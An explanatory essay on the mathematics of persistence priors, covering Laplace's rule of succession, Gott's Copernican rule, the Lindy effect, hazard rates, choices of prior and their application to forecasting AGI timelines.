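# Formal arguments for expecting things to continue, and where they fail

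## What a persistence prior claims and the mathematics it uses

A persistence prior is a starting probability that something will continue, based mainly on how long it has continued so far. People use such priors informally when they trust an old firm over a new one. Three attempts to make this habit exact dominate the literature, and each calculates a probability from an age or a count of past trials. They are the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace derived in the early nineteenth century; the Lindy effect, which the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot described in 1982 and the essayist Nassim Taleb later developed; and the Copernican argument of the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott.

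In *The Lindy Effect*, Ord (2023) compares two books, one in print for three years and the other for three hundred. Most people would expect the younger book to go out of print first, even if they knew nothing about either book's contents or sales. Defending that expectation requires explaining how age can be evidence of future survival, and how much weight it should get.

People who give low odds of catastrophe from advanced AI often use the same reasoning, appealing to the long record of things carrying on. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* covers eight weeks of joint work in 2023 between forecasters who disagreed about the danger. It describes the sceptics as "somewhat anchored on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly". The worried group started from a different record, in which the arrival of a more intelligent species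 has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

### Prior, posterior and updating

Bayesian statisticians treat a probability as a degree of belief that changes with evidence. The prior is the probability before a piece of evidence arrives, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. They update by multiplying the prior odds by how many times likelier the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other, which gives the posterior odds.

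Gott (2007) illustrates the step with two urns in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*. One holds balls numbered 1 to 10, and the other holds balls numbered 1 to 1,000. You pick an urn at random, so the prior odds are even, and draw ball number 7. The chance of drawing that ball is 1 in 10 from the 10-ball urn and 1 in 1,000 from the other, so the draw is 100 times more likely if you picked the 10-ball urn. The odds in favor of that urn therefore rise to 100 to 1, and its probability rises from 50% to about 99%.

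A persistence prior starts from a thing's age. The probability it gives is a posterior with respect to age and a prior for any evidence learned later. Suppose a restaurant's age gives it an even chance of closing within ten years, and its owner then puts the building up for sale. If owners do this four times as often when the restaurant will close in that period as when it won't, the odds of closure rise from 1:1 to 4:1, or 80%, so the estimate from age alone was incomplete.

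### The survival function and the hazard rate

T is the total lifespan of a thing, A is the time it has lasted so far, and t is further time. The survival function, S(x), is the probability that T is greater than x. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the thing ends now, given that it has not ended yet. Either function determines the other, but *Measuring and modeling interventions in aging* (2018), a paper on lifespan data in biology, notes that the hazard often makes a pattern of mortality easier to see.

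Suppose 100 shops open on the same day, and 80 are still open after one year, 60 after two and 45 after three, so S(3) is 45%. Fifteen shops close during the third year, which is 15% of the original 100 but 25% of the 60 still open at its start. The hazard for the third year is therefore 25%, which is the figure a landlord needs to judge how likely a tenant at its second anniversary is to close within the next year.

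The same counts turn an age into a forecast. A shop that is one year old belongs to the group of 80, and 45 of those 80 reach their third anniversary, so its chance of two more years is 45/80, or about 56%. In general:

Probability of lasting at least t more, given age A = S(A + t) / S(A)

*Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008), a physicist's critique of Gott, explains the effect of this division. Learning the age rules out every lifespan shorter than A, and if that is all anyone has learned, the longer lifespans keep their relative weights. The forecast then depends entirely on the shape of the survival function beyond A, which the age alone does not determine. That shape has to come from data on similar things or from an assumption, and most of the argument about persistence priors is over which assumption to choose.

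In continuous time, the survival function S(x) equals e raised to minus the area under the hazard curve from 0 to x. If the hazard is 0.1 a year for five years and then 0.2 a year for the next five, the area is 1.5. Since e to the power −1.5 is about 0.22, roughly 22% of such things would last ten years.

### Rising, constant and falling hazard

As something ages, its expected remaining life shortens if its hazard rate rises with age, stays the same if the rate is constant and lengthens if the rate falls. *Gini-Type Index for Ageing/Rejuvenating Populations* (2014) calls populations in these three cases "ageing", "non-aging" and "rejuvenating".

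People age in this sense. Under Gompertz's law, a long-standing description of human mortality, the death rate above age 35 doubles about every ten years. Richmond and Roehner (2015), in *Predictive implications of Gompertz's law*, find that the pattern holds past 100 and calculate that the rate would reach 1 at age 120, when everyone in a population of 1,000 would die within the year. The curve above age 106 is extrapolated because too few people live that long to provide data. Treated as a hazard rate, these figures give a 60-year-old a median of about 20 more years and an 80-year-old about 8. The 80-year-old can expect to die older than the 60-year-old, but has less time left.

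A radioactive atom does not age. Its hazard rate is a constant, k, so its survival function S(x) is e to the power −kx. The chance that an atom of age A lasts a further time t is S(A + t) divided by S(A), which is e to the power −kt and does not depend on A. Statisticians call such a lifetime memoryless, or exponential, and no other continuous distribution has a constant hazard rate. If an isotope has a half-life of ten years, an atom that has lasted a century has a 50% chance of lasting another ten years, the same as an atom that formed this morning. A few living things come close to this. *Measuring and modeling interventions in aging* reports that the naked mole rat has a nearly constant hazard.

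In other cases the hazard falls with age. Ord gives the example of many insects, frogs and grasses, which produce large numbers of offspring and lose most of them early. An individual that survives this period has better prospects than a newborn, at least until ageing raises its hazard again. The table compares the three patterns by the chance of lasting ten more years. Its last row uses a hazard rate of 1/A, where A is age in years, so something aged 40 faces a rate of 1/40 a year.

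| Hazard | Example | At 40 | At 60 | At 80 | At 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | A person, on the figures of Richmond and Roehner | 95% | 80% | 41% | 3% |
| Constant | An atom with a half-life of ten years | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Falling | A thing with hazard rate 1/A | 80% | 86% | 89% | 91% |

### Gott's rule

The percentages in the last row come from a formula that Gott published in *Nature*, in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). Gott's rule gives the probability that something which has lasted A will last at least t more:

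A / (A + t)

After 10 years, the chance of 10 more is 10/20, or 50%. The chance of 30 more is 10/40, or 25%, and the chance of 90 more is 10%. Only the ratio of t to A matters, so the percentages would be the same if the years were minutes or centuries. *Against the Copernicans* (2007), a blog post written against the whole approach, gives the formula for a range. The chance that the remaining time falls between a and b times the age is 1/(a + 1) − 1/(b + 1). Setting a to 1/39 and b to 39 produces the 95% range that Gott usually quotes. For something 10 years old, the remaining time then runs from about three months to 390 years, a range so wide that it rarely rules out much.

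Gott's rule gives the three-year-old book in Ord's example an even chance of staying in print for three more years and about a 1% chance of lasting another 300. The 300-year-old book has an even chance of lasting another 300. If the two books' fates are independent, the probability that the younger one goes out of print first is about 96%.

The formula is just as easy to apply where it makes no sense. Caves imagines a baseball fan who tells a 60-year-old at the game that he has a 50% chance of living to 120, and tells the parents of a one-month-old that their baby has a 2.5% chance of dying before tomorrow's game. Both numbers follow from the rule, but on the Gompertz figures above, the 60-year-old's chance of reaching 120 is less than one in a million. Caves concludes that the rule is the best available bet when nobody can identify a time scale for the thing in question, but that people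 can identify one for most things, including human institutions.

Three arguments nevertheless lead to this formula or something close to it. Laplace's rule of succession gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) that an event happens on the next trial after n trials without it. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* shows that this implies an even chance that an unbroken run of n days continues for at least n + 1 more. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) extends the rule to continuous time and obtains 1/(1 + t/A), which is Gott's rule with top and bottom divided by A. The Lindy effect gives the same formula if the median remaining life always equals the age. Ord shows that a thing then has a 1/3 chance of reaching three times its present age and a 1/4 chance of reaching four times. Gott's own argument assumes that we look at the thing at a random moment of its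 life.

This agreement is weaker support than it first appears. Laplace and Gott both begin by assuming almost nothing about how long such things usually last, so it is not very surprising that they reach similar answers. *Past Longevity as Evidence for the Future* (2022) rejects Gott's arguments as flawed and contradictory, yet finds one of his conclusions both plausible and mathematically equivalent to Laplace's rule, which it calls notorious as well as famous. The Lindy effect, by contrast, is supported by data when it has been measured in a class of things, but only for that class.

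### Stationarity and the uninformative observer

Much of the dispute over whether a past duration supports a forecast is about two assumptions. One is stationarity, which means that the process that could end the thing does not change over time. For example, a bridge might stand for fifty years with a 1% chance of collapse each year, until a new port sends much heavier lorries across it and the chance rises to 10%. Its probability of lasting ten more years drops from about 90% to about 35%. Gott's rule gives 50/60, or 83%, on the day before the port opens and on the day after, because it uses only the bridge's age. The fifty years of safe crossings are evidence about how the bridge holds up under lighter traffic.

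A falling hazard, as in the last row of the table, is compatible with stationarity, which means that the process never changes. Ord illustrates this with an atom whose half-life nobody knows. The atom's own hazard rate is constant, but each year that it survives makes a high rate less plausible, so an observer's estimate of the rate falls. A persistence prior can therefore be reasonable for something that is not growing more robust, provided that it faces the same process in the future as in the past.

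The other assumption is that the observer is uninformative, meaning that the time of looking is unrelated to where the thing stands in its lifespan. A wedding guest does not meet this condition. One hour after the ceremony, Gott's rule would give the marriage an even chance of ending within the next hour. Gott refuses to apply the rule at weddings, because the guests have come to see the marriage begin. He does accept it for couples who were already married on 27 May 1993, the day his paper appeared, because nobody chose that date with their marriages in mind.

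## Laplace's rule of succession and its assumptions

Laplace's rule gives an event that hasn't occurred in n trials a chance of 1/(n + 2) of occurring on the next one. It is meant for events whose chance is unknown but the same on every trial.

Laplace's *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814, English translation 1902) introduces the rule with an urn of two balls, each either white or black. Someone draws a ball, puts it back and draws again, and both draws are white. The urn must then hold either one ball of each colour or two white balls. A mixed urn produces two white draws with probability 1/4, and an all-white urn produces them every time. If the two kinds of urn were equally likely beforehand, the probability is now 1/5 that the urn is mixed and 4/5 that it is all white. The chance of a third white draw is therefore 1/5 × 1/2 + 4/5 × 1, or 9/10. The rule of succession extends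 this calculation to an urn that might hold any proportion of white balls.

### Deriving the rule

Let p be the chance of the event on each trial. The derivation assumes that p is constant, that the trials are independent once p is fixed, and that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely before the trials begin. Statisticians call this last assumption a uniform prior.

If p were known, the chance of n trials without an event would be (1 − p)^n. Since it is unknown, the calculation averages this quantity over all values of p. Cut the Knot's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* does so with a row of urns that hold the same number of balls, in every possible mixture of two colours from none red to all red. Someone picks an urn at random and draws from it repeatedly, replacing the ball each time. With eleven urns of ten balls, the chance of a third red ball after two red ones is about 79%.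 It falls towards 75% as the urns become larger and more numerous, and in the limit the average becomes an integral:

Chance of n trials without an event = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 1)

By the same formula, the chance of n + 1 trials without an event is 1/(n + 2). Dividing this by 1/(n + 1), the chance of n trials without an event, gives the chance that the next trial has no event, given that the first n had none. The result is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so the chance of an event on the next trial is 1/(n + 2).

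The same division gives the chance that the run lasts at least k more trials:

(n + 1) / (n + k + 1)

This equals one half when k is n + 1, so the median run has n + 1 quiet trials still to come. After ten quiet trials, the event has a 1/12 chance on the next one. The chance of ten more quiet trials is 11/21, or 52%, and the chance of a hundred more is about 10%. Raising 11/12 to the tenth power gives 42% for the next ten, which is too low because each further quiet trial lowers the estimate of p.

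Yudkowsky and Cotton-Barratt, in *Laplace's Rule of Succession*, prove the rule without integrals, using a billiard table that the English clergyman Thomas Bayes imagined in the eighteenth century. A player rolls one ball, marks where it stops, and then rolls others. A ball that stops to the right of the mark counts as an event. Suppose n balls have all stopped to the left. The next ball is equally likely to take any of the n + 2 places in the left-to-right order, and only one of those places is to the right of the mark, so the probability of an event is 1/(n + 2). The position of the first ball represents the unknown p, and the assumption that it is equally likely to stop anywhere is the uniform prior.

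The rule also holds when the number of possible trials is finite. Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, traces the finite version to the Swiss mathematicians Pierre Prevost and Simon L'Huilier in 1799, and the philosopher C. D. Broad rediscovered it in 1918. They considered drawing balls from a finite urn without replacement, and assumed that every possible number of black balls was equally likely. The answer was again 1/(n + 2), whatever the size of the urn.

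### The sunrise problem

Laplace's example was the rising of the sun. He took recorded history to span 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and from that unbroken record of sunrises calculated odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise the next day. His formula also gives an even chance that sunrises will continue for another 1,826,214 days, or about 5,000 years. Zabell uses it to calculate a 56% chance that they will continue for 4,000 more years, correcting a German philosopher's figure of 2/3.

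Many later writers ridiculed Laplace's sunrise calculation, usually without quoting the sentence that follows it. His odds were for someone who knew only the number of past sunrises. He adds there that the odds are "incomparably greater" for anyone who understands what regulates the days and seasons and sees that nothing at present can interrupt it.

Before Laplace used the sunrise example, David Hume wrote in 1739 that anyone who called tomorrow's sunrise merely probable would appear ridiculous. Richard Price, who published Bayes's work posthumously, replied by imagining a person new to the world who sees the sun return a million times. Price gave odds of about 2 to the millionth power to one. The French naturalist Buffon later copied the method and reached a number with more than 650,000 digits. Both men gave odds that the sun's chance of rising is above one half, a condition that a 51%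 chance would meet, whereas Laplace's rule gives the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow.

Augustus De Morgan, who spread Laplace's ideas in England, described the rule's probabilities as minimum values that other knowledge could raise. Knowing what keeps the sun rising does raise the probability of another sunrise, but in other cases knowledge can lower the rule's figure. For example, the rule gives a torch that has worked on each of the last hundred nights a 1/102 chance of failing tonight, but someone who knows that its batteries last about a hundred nights should expect it to fail soon.

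### Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

Laplace's critics asked why a series of real events should behave like draws from an urn. In 1924 the English logician W. E. Johnson replaced the urn with a judgement about order, which statisticians now call exchangeability, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti built a general theory on the same idea. A person who judges a series exchangeable gives the same probability to every ordering of the same outcomes.

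Under Laplace's rule, the order of outcomes doesn't affect a sequence's probability. For example, suppose one event occurs in four trials. If it occurs last, the sequence has a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 1/5 = 1/20. If it occurs second, the probability is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5, which is also 1/20.

De Finetti proved in 1931 that anyone who judges an endless series exchangeable must assign the same probabilities as someone who believes in a fixed but unknown p and has a prior over its values. In this theorem, p is the event's long-run frequency. Exchangeability therefore replaces two of the assumptions in the derivation, a constant p and independent trials, but it does not determine the prior. To recover Laplace's number, Johnson needed a second postulate, that every possible total of events is equally likely.

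Zabell describes de Finetti's result as a coherence explanation of induction. People who judge the past and future exchangeable are inconsistent unless they expect future frequencies to resemble past ones, at least after enough trials. The theorem doesn't help them decide whether to make that judgement.

Exchangeability also does not guarantee that a long run makes its own continuation more likely. Laplace imagined a player who changes the coin before every throw, and concluded that past throws then reveal nothing about future ones. If every coin comes from the same well-mixed supply, the throws are still exchangeable, because the order of the results makes no difference. A run can even make its continuation less likely. In a shuffled pack of 52 cards, all orders are equally likely, but if the first 40 cards include no ace, the next is an ace with probability 4/12. Laplace's rule would give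 1/42. De Finetti's theorem for infinite series does not cover the pack, which is finite, but he also gave a general rule for finite series that handles such cases.

A person can test the judgement that order doesn't matter by swapping an early outcome with a late one and asking whether the new history is just as believable. Sunrises fail this test. Zabell points out that a sunrise tomorrow followed by none the next day is very improbable, but a missed sunrise tomorrow followed by a normal one is far more improbable. Whatever stopped the sun from rising once would probably stop it again.

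Exchangeability also fails for more ordinary reasons. A learner driver makes more mistakes in the first month than in the twelfth, so a record with the mistakes at the end is less probable than one with the same number at the start. Wear has the opposite effect, since an old washing machine breaks down more often than a new one. On a road where traffic grows every year, jams become more likely over time. A change of regime can also split a series, as when a factory's owner abolishes its safety rules and the earlier accident record is no longer exchangeable with the later one. In each case the hazard rate changes, so a forecaster needs to know when the events happened as well as how many there were.

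An unbroken run provides no evidence about whether the trials are exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't matter. If a record contains both events and quiet trials, a statistician can check whether the events cluster near the beginning or the end. A record of 1,000 quiet trials looks the same in every order, so the case for exchangeability has to come from knowledge of how the event could happen.

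### How much the prior on p matters

Even if the trials are exchangeable, the forecast depends on the prior over p, and statisticians have proposed several priors meant to express having little information. The uniform prior has the same effect as adding one imaginary event and one imaginary quiet trial to the record. The Jeffreys prior adds half of each. Its density is proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)), which places more weight near 0 and 1, so it gives about a 20% chance that p is below 0.1, compared with 10% under the uniform prior. After n trials without an event, the formula that Yudkowsky and Cotton-Barratt give for this prior reduces to a 1/(2n + 2) chance of an event on the next trial.

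A more extreme prior, named after the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, has density proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)). It adds nothing to the record, so the forecast equals the observed frequency. Its total weight is infinite, so it is not a true probability distribution. Updating it produces one only once the record contains at least one event and one quiet trial. After an unbroken run of quiet trials, the formula gives the event a chance of zero, although strictly speaking there is no valid forecast. The table shows the chance of the event on the next trial under each prior.

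| Trials without an event | Uniform | Jeffreys | Haldane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 25% | 0% |
| 10 | 8.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.05% | 0% |

Enough data makes the choice of prior unimportant when the record is mixed. After 1,000 trials with 300 events, all three priors give a 30.0% chance of an event on the next trial. When no events have occurred, the proportional difference between the uniform and Jeffreys estimates grows with more trials, even though the absolute difference shrinks. The uniform prior's estimate is 1.3 times the Jeffreys estimate after one trial, 1.8 times after ten and almost exactly twice after 1,000.

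Long forecasts depend on the proportional difference. After 1,000 quiet trials, the uniform prior gives a 50% chance of 1,000 more, and the Jeffreys prior gives 71%. This gap does not close as the record grows, and after a million quiet trials the two priors still give 50% and 71% for the next million. The rule's result that a run has an even chance of roughly doubling therefore comes from the uniform prior, and a long record does not confirm it.

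In 1932 Johnson made the freedom explicit by deriving a family of rules with an adjustable positive number, k. With two possible outcomes, the chance of the event after n trials without it is k/(n + 2k). Setting k to 1 gives Laplace's rule, and setting it to 1/2 gives the Jeffreys version. After ten trials without the event, a k of 10 gives 33% and a k of 0.01 gives 0.1%. A large k suits someone who already has good reason to think the chance is near one half. For example, a person tossing an ordinary coin should not change their estimate much after ten heads.

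### Can the rule support an exact law?

Broad noticed in 1918 that Laplace's assumptions make it almost impossible to confirm a general law. If there are N trials in total and the first n pass without an event, the chance that all N do is (n + 1)/(N + 1). Suppose a region has a million ravens and a naturalist has seen 1,000 of them, all black. The next raven has a 99.9% chance of being black, but the chance that every raven in the region is black is only 0.1%. In an endless series, the chance that the event never happens is zero, however many trials have passed without it.

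Some defenders of Laplace accepted this result. De Morgan held that no finite experience could make it probable that the future would always agree with the past. But people do seem to learn some exact laws from experience, and the zero probability that the rule gives such laws comes from its prior. The prior treats every total number of events in N trials as equally likely, so "no events at all" starts with a probability of 1/(N + 1). This approaches zero as N grows, and no amount of evidence can raise a probability of zero.

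In 1919, Harold Jeffreys and the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch published a remedy that puts positive prior probability on exactly p = 0 and exactly p = 1, and spreads the rest over the values between. Yudkowsky and Cotton-Barratt likewise argue that, even in Laplace's day, "always" and "never" deserved more weight than other frequencies for the sunrise.

Giving some prior probability to a law that forbids the event changes the forecast a great deal. Suppose a scientist gives a 1% prior to such a law, under which p is exactly 0, and spreads the other 99% evenly over the values of p from 0 to 1. A run of n quiet trials is certain under the law and has probability 1/(n + 1) under the uniform alternative, so it multiplies the odds in favour of the law by n + 1. Those odds start at 1 to 99. The law's probability is about 50% after 99 quiet trials and 91% after 1,000. The chance of an event on the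 next trial is then about 1 in 11,000, compared with 1 in 1,002 under Laplace's rule, and the chance that the event never happens is 91%, compared with zero. With Laplace's sunrise record, even a prior of one in a million for the law would rise to about 65%.

Zabell argues that leaving out this extra weight is not neutral, because a prior of zero amounts to certainty that the law is false. This is persuasive for laws of nature, but less so for a company or a bridge, which everyone knows can end. For such things, the practical question is how much prior weight to put on very small values of p, which has a similar effect to the extra weight over any period of interest. In both cases, the size of the weight has to be based on something other than the run itself.

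### Norton's objection to ignorance priors

Laplace's uniform prior relies on what John Maynard Keynes called the principle of indifference, under which possibilities are equally probable if there is no reason to prefer one over another. The prior gives an event a probability of one half before the first trial. Keynes asked whether every statement in Arabic therefore has a probability of one half for someone who knows no Arabic.

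The philosopher of science John Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, accepts the principle of indifference but denies that the resulting beliefs can be probabilities. In one of his examples, a glass contains water and wine, and the ratio of water to wine is between 1/2 and 2. If all values of that ratio are equally likely, the chance that the glass holds more water than wine is 2/3. But the ratio of wine to water is also between 1/2 and 2, and if all its values are equally likely, the chance is 1/3. Someone who knows only the limits has no reason to prefer either ratio, because the two descriptions are identical except that "water" and "wine" are swapped.

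A natural response is to look for a distribution that gives the same answer under both descriptions. Such distributions exist for the wine and water, but Norton shows that the strategy fails for a quantity x known only to lie between 0 and 1. Relabelling x as 1 − x gives an equally good description, and repeating the relabelling restores the original. If someone is equally ignorant under both descriptions, values above 0.5 must be as probable as values below 0.5. Relabelling x as 1 − √(2x − x²) can also be reversed by repeating it, but it maps the values above 0.5 to those below about 0.134. The range below 0.134 must then be as probable as the whole range below 0.5, which leaves no probability for anything between 0.134 and 0.5. Repeating the argument from other starting points removes the probability from every part of the interval, so no distribution can meet all these conditions.

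Laplace's p is also a number between 0 and 1, but people know that it is the chance of an event on each trial. The formula with the square root has no obvious meaning for a chance, whereas exchanging p and 1 − p just swaps the names of the two outcomes. A defender of Laplace could therefore require symmetry under that exchange alone. But the uniform, Jeffreys and Haldane priors all have this symmetry, so this requirement doesn't determine which one to use. The chance of at least one event in two trials is also a meaningful description. A uniform prior on p gives only a 29% probability that this chance is below one half, so it is not uniform on the two-trial chance. For the same reason, the rule's answer depends on whether someone counts a history in days or years.

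Norton concludes that someone in complete ignorance would believe every uncertain statement, and its negation, to the same degree. They would then believe "the man is French" as strongly as "the man is French or Irish", which the rules of probability do not allow if there is some chance that he is Irish. In *Cosmic Confusions* (2012), Norton argues that using probabilities conflates evidence that fails to support a claim with evidence against it. The uniform prior, for example, is meant to express ignorance about p, but it gives a 99% probability that p is above 0.01, so someone who adopts it for a kind of disaster assumes that the disaster is very unlikely to be rare.

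Benétreau-Dupin (2014), in *The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much*, grants that this objection succeeds against anyone who represents ignorance with a single uniform distribution. He instead uses a set of distributions, which he compares to a committee. The members start with different priors and update on the same evidence in the usual way. The committee's opinion is whatever its members agree on.

A committee with every possible prior would represent complete ignorance, but it could never learn. Some members would be so dogmatic that no realistic amount of evidence could move them, so the committee's probabilities would still range from 0 to 1 after any record. Benétreau-Dupin therefore follows statisticians who settle for "near-ignorance", a broad set of priors that leaves out the dogmatic ones.

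For example, the members of a committee could each add two imaginary trials to the record, as Laplace's rule does, but divide them differently between events and non-events. Their counts of imaginary events could range from 0.1 to 1.9. Before any real trials, their estimates run from 5% to 95%. After ten trials without an event, they run from 0.8% to 16%, and after 1,000, from 0.01% to 0.19%. The estimates fall, but the highest is always 19 times the lowest, and that ratio depends on which members were chosen.

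De Finetti's followers answer Norton differently, saying that a prior was never supposed to follow from ignorance. On Zabell's account, possibilities are equally probable when a person judges them so, and this judgement is an input to the calculation. That avoids the contradictions, but the 1/(n + 2) then holds only for people who share the judgement. A committee's range shows this disagreement but sometimes leaves it unclear what to do. Suppose a firm should insure against an event whenever the event's chance on the next trial is above 5%. After ten trials without the event, some members would buy the insurance and others would not. Benétreau-Dupin lists several rules for such cases. The firm would buy if it compared the worst expected results of each choice, but not if it compared the best. After 1,000 trials without the event, every member would go without insurance.

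## Choosing the time unit, the start date and the first-year probability

Laplace's rule needs a number of past trials, but many records give only a length of time. Sevilla and Erdil imagine two seismologists, Ada and Byron, in a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. Both use the rule to estimate the chance that the next ten years will also pass without one. Ada treats the decade as one trial and gets 2/3, or about 67%. Byron treats it as ten one-year trials and gets 11/21, or about 52%.

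Dividing the decade into n equal trials gives a probability of (n + 1)/(2n + 1). Monthly trials give 50.2%, and the probability approaches 1/2 as the trials get shorter.

Ada and Byron disagree because they apply the uniform prior to different quantities. Ada assumes that every value of the chance per decade is equally likely, so before seeing any data she gives a quiet decade a probability of 1/2. Byron makes the same assumption about the chance per year, so his probability for a quiet decade is 1/2 × 2/3 × ... × 10/11 = 1/11. With monthly trials it would be 1/121. Nothing about earthquakes favours any of these starting points, and the choice matters more for longer forecasts. After one quiet decade, Ada gives a quiet century a 17% chance and Byron gives it 10%.

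### A rule that works in any unit

Sevilla and Erdil's fix replaces separate trials with a Poisson process, in which events happen at a constant average rate λ (the hazard rate), whatever has happened before. The chance of no event in a time x is then e^(−λx). Since λ is unknown, they need a prior for it that stays the same when the unit of time changes.

This requirement almost determines the prior. A rate between 0.1 and 1 per decade is the same as a rate between 0.01 and 0.1 per year. If the prior is the same in both units, it must put equal weight on the ranges 0.01 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 1 per year. The same holds for any other conversion, so the weight on a range can depend only on the ratio of its ends. The density with this property, known as the scale-invariant prior, is proportional to 1/λ. Its total weight is infinite, as with the Haldane prior, but it gives usable forecasts once the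 record contains an event. After r events in a time A, the chance of no event in a further time t is (A/(A + t))^r.

If there have been no events, r is zero and the formula gives a 100% chance that none will ever happen. Sevilla and Erdil avoid this by adding a "virtual success", an imaginary event like the one that Laplace's uniform prior adds to a record. The likelihood of one event in a time A is proportional to λe^(−λA). Multiplying it by the prior, 1/λ, leaves e^(−λA), and averaging over all rates gives:

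Chance of no event in a further time t = ∫₀^∞ e^(−λt) e^(−λA) dλ / ∫₀^∞ e^(−λA) dλ = A / (A + t)

This is Gott's rule, so Ada and Byron would both give a 1/2 chance of another quiet decade.

Sevilla and Erdil derive the same formula in two other ways. One is to divide the past into equal trials, apply Laplace's rule and let the number of trials grow without limit. The other is a simplified form of Solomonoff induction, a method that gives more prior weight to patterns that a short computer program can produce. The simplified form includes only programs that print a run of zeros and then ones for ever, and it gives a run of k zeros a prior weight of about 1/k². After n zeros, the chance of at least n more is about 1/2. Both derivations assume that the event will eventually happen.

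However, independence from the time unit does not establish Gott's rule. Adding half a virtual success instead of a whole one gives the square root of A/(A + t), which also doesn't depend on the unit. Ten quiet years would then give a 71% chance of ten more, and the median remaining time would be three times the age. The two results differ in the same way as those from the uniform and Jeffreys priors. The limit of shorter and shorter trials gives Gott's rule only because the calculation starts from Laplace's prior.

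Estimates depend less on these choices when the record contains events. In 2022, Sevilla and Erdil estimated the chance that Chile would have an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more before 2030. Using only the most recent such earthquake, seven years earlier, they got 52% with the scale-invariant prior. They then used the last three, which covered twelve years, but did not count the earliest as evidence about the rate because it only marks where the record begins. The scale-invariant prior then gave 62%, and Laplace's rule with monthly trials gave 76%. With the last fourteen earthquakes, going back to 1906, the scale-invariant prior gave 56% and Laplace's rule with yearly trials gave 60%.

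### The chance in the first year

When something has just begun, Gott's rule gives it almost no chance of lasting any fixed length of time. A month-old building would have an even chance of coming down within the next month. Sevilla and Erdil therefore advise against using their formula when the record is much shorter than the forecast period. Changing the time unit does not help, because the prior leaves out everything people knew about buildings before this one opened.

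Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, examines this fault in a forecast of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. The report dates the start of AI research to a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College. If each year is a trial, Laplace's rule would have put the chance of AGI at 50% in the first year and 91% within ten, though ambitious research projects rarely succeed so fast.

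Later failures lower the estimate from Laplace's rule but do not remove the error introduced by its first-year probability. After 64 years without AGI, the rule gave a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and a 20% chance in the sixteen years to the end of 2036. These figures reflect only the record of failure, so someone who also had reason to doubt success at the start should arrive at lower ones. For the same reason, the rule usually overstates the chance of unprecedented events that people had reason to think unlikely in their first year.

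Davidson's fix is to choose the first-trial probability, the chance of the event in the first period in which it could happen. Call this chance 1/M. He represents uncertainty about p, the chance of the event on each trial, with a beta distribution, a family that includes the uniform and Jeffreys priors. Using any beta distribution has the effect of adding imaginary trials to the record, and the average value of p is the share of those trials in which the event occurs. One imaginary trial with the event and M − 1 without it therefore give an average of 1/M.

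The density of this prior is (M − 1)(1 − p)^(M − 2). With it in place of the uniform prior, the calculation behind Laplace's rule gives the chance of n trials without an event:

(M − 1) / (M − 1 + n)

The next trial is then quiet with probability (M − 1 + n)/(M + n), so the chance of an event is:

1 / (M + n)

Setting M to 2 gives Laplace's rule. With M at 300, the chance of success on the next trial after 64 failures is 1/364 instead of 1/66, and the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 falls from 20% to 4%.

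Davidson has also written the denominator as n + M + 2 while describing 1/M as the first-trial probability. This is inconsistent, because with no past trials that formula gives 1/(M + 2). The formula would be correct if M were the number of imaginary quiet trials added to the two already in Laplace's rule. With a first-trial probability of 1/M, the beta prior gives 1/(M + n). The two formulas differ little when M is large.

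The repair also solves the problem of units, provided the first-trial probability comes from a judgement about a fixed length of time. Suppose a forecaster thinks a new field has a 10% chance of reaching its goal in its first 20 years. The first-trial probability is then 1/181 if a trial is a year, and 1/2,161 if it is a month. After 64 years of failure, both versions give a 6.2% chance of success in the next 16 years.

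Choosing a larger M has the same effect on the forecast as lengthening the record. For example, raising M from 2 to 300 is equivalent to adding 298 failed years under Laplace's rule. Laplace's rule is close enough for something that has already lasted far longer than anyone expected, because the real record outweighs the years added by a larger M. The correction matters for a new technology or a new building, where most of the forecast comes from M.

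### What should the first-trial probability be?

Davidson calls the result a semi-informative prior because it uses some background knowledge but no detailed account of how anyone might build AGI. Of its four inputs, the first-trial probability has the largest effect. The others are the number of virtual successes, the start date and the definition of a trial.

He estimates the first-trial probability from reference classes, sets of past cases that seem relevant to the present one. The class he trusts most consists of ambitious technologies that an established scientific field set out to build. He lists 11 successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. Since this list leaves out failures, he assumes a more cautious 25% chance of success within 100 years, which corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/300.

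His other classes give similar or somewhat higher numbers. He calculates that AGI's first-trial probability should be below 1/130 if there have been two technological changes in history as large as AGI would be. He gets a limit of 1/100 by asking how many of the transformative technologies now under development could plausibly arrive in a single decade. His best data are for notable mathematical conjectures, which have about a 1/170 chance of being solved each year, but solving one may have little in common with building AGI.

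Davidson considers all of these arguments fairly weak. He settles on a first-year probability between 1/1,000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central figure, and accepts that others could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more. If each year counts as one trial, this range gives a 1.5% to 8.9% chance of AGI by 2036.

The record of failure contributes little to the low figures. With a first-trial probability of 1/1,000, a forecaster who knew nothing of the 64 failed years would give a 1.6% chance of success in any 16-year period. Adding the failures lowers this only to 1.5%. So someone who says AGI is very unlikely soon because researchers have tried for decades is relying mostly on a belief that it was very hard to begin with. That belief may be right, but the failed decades are weak evidence for it.

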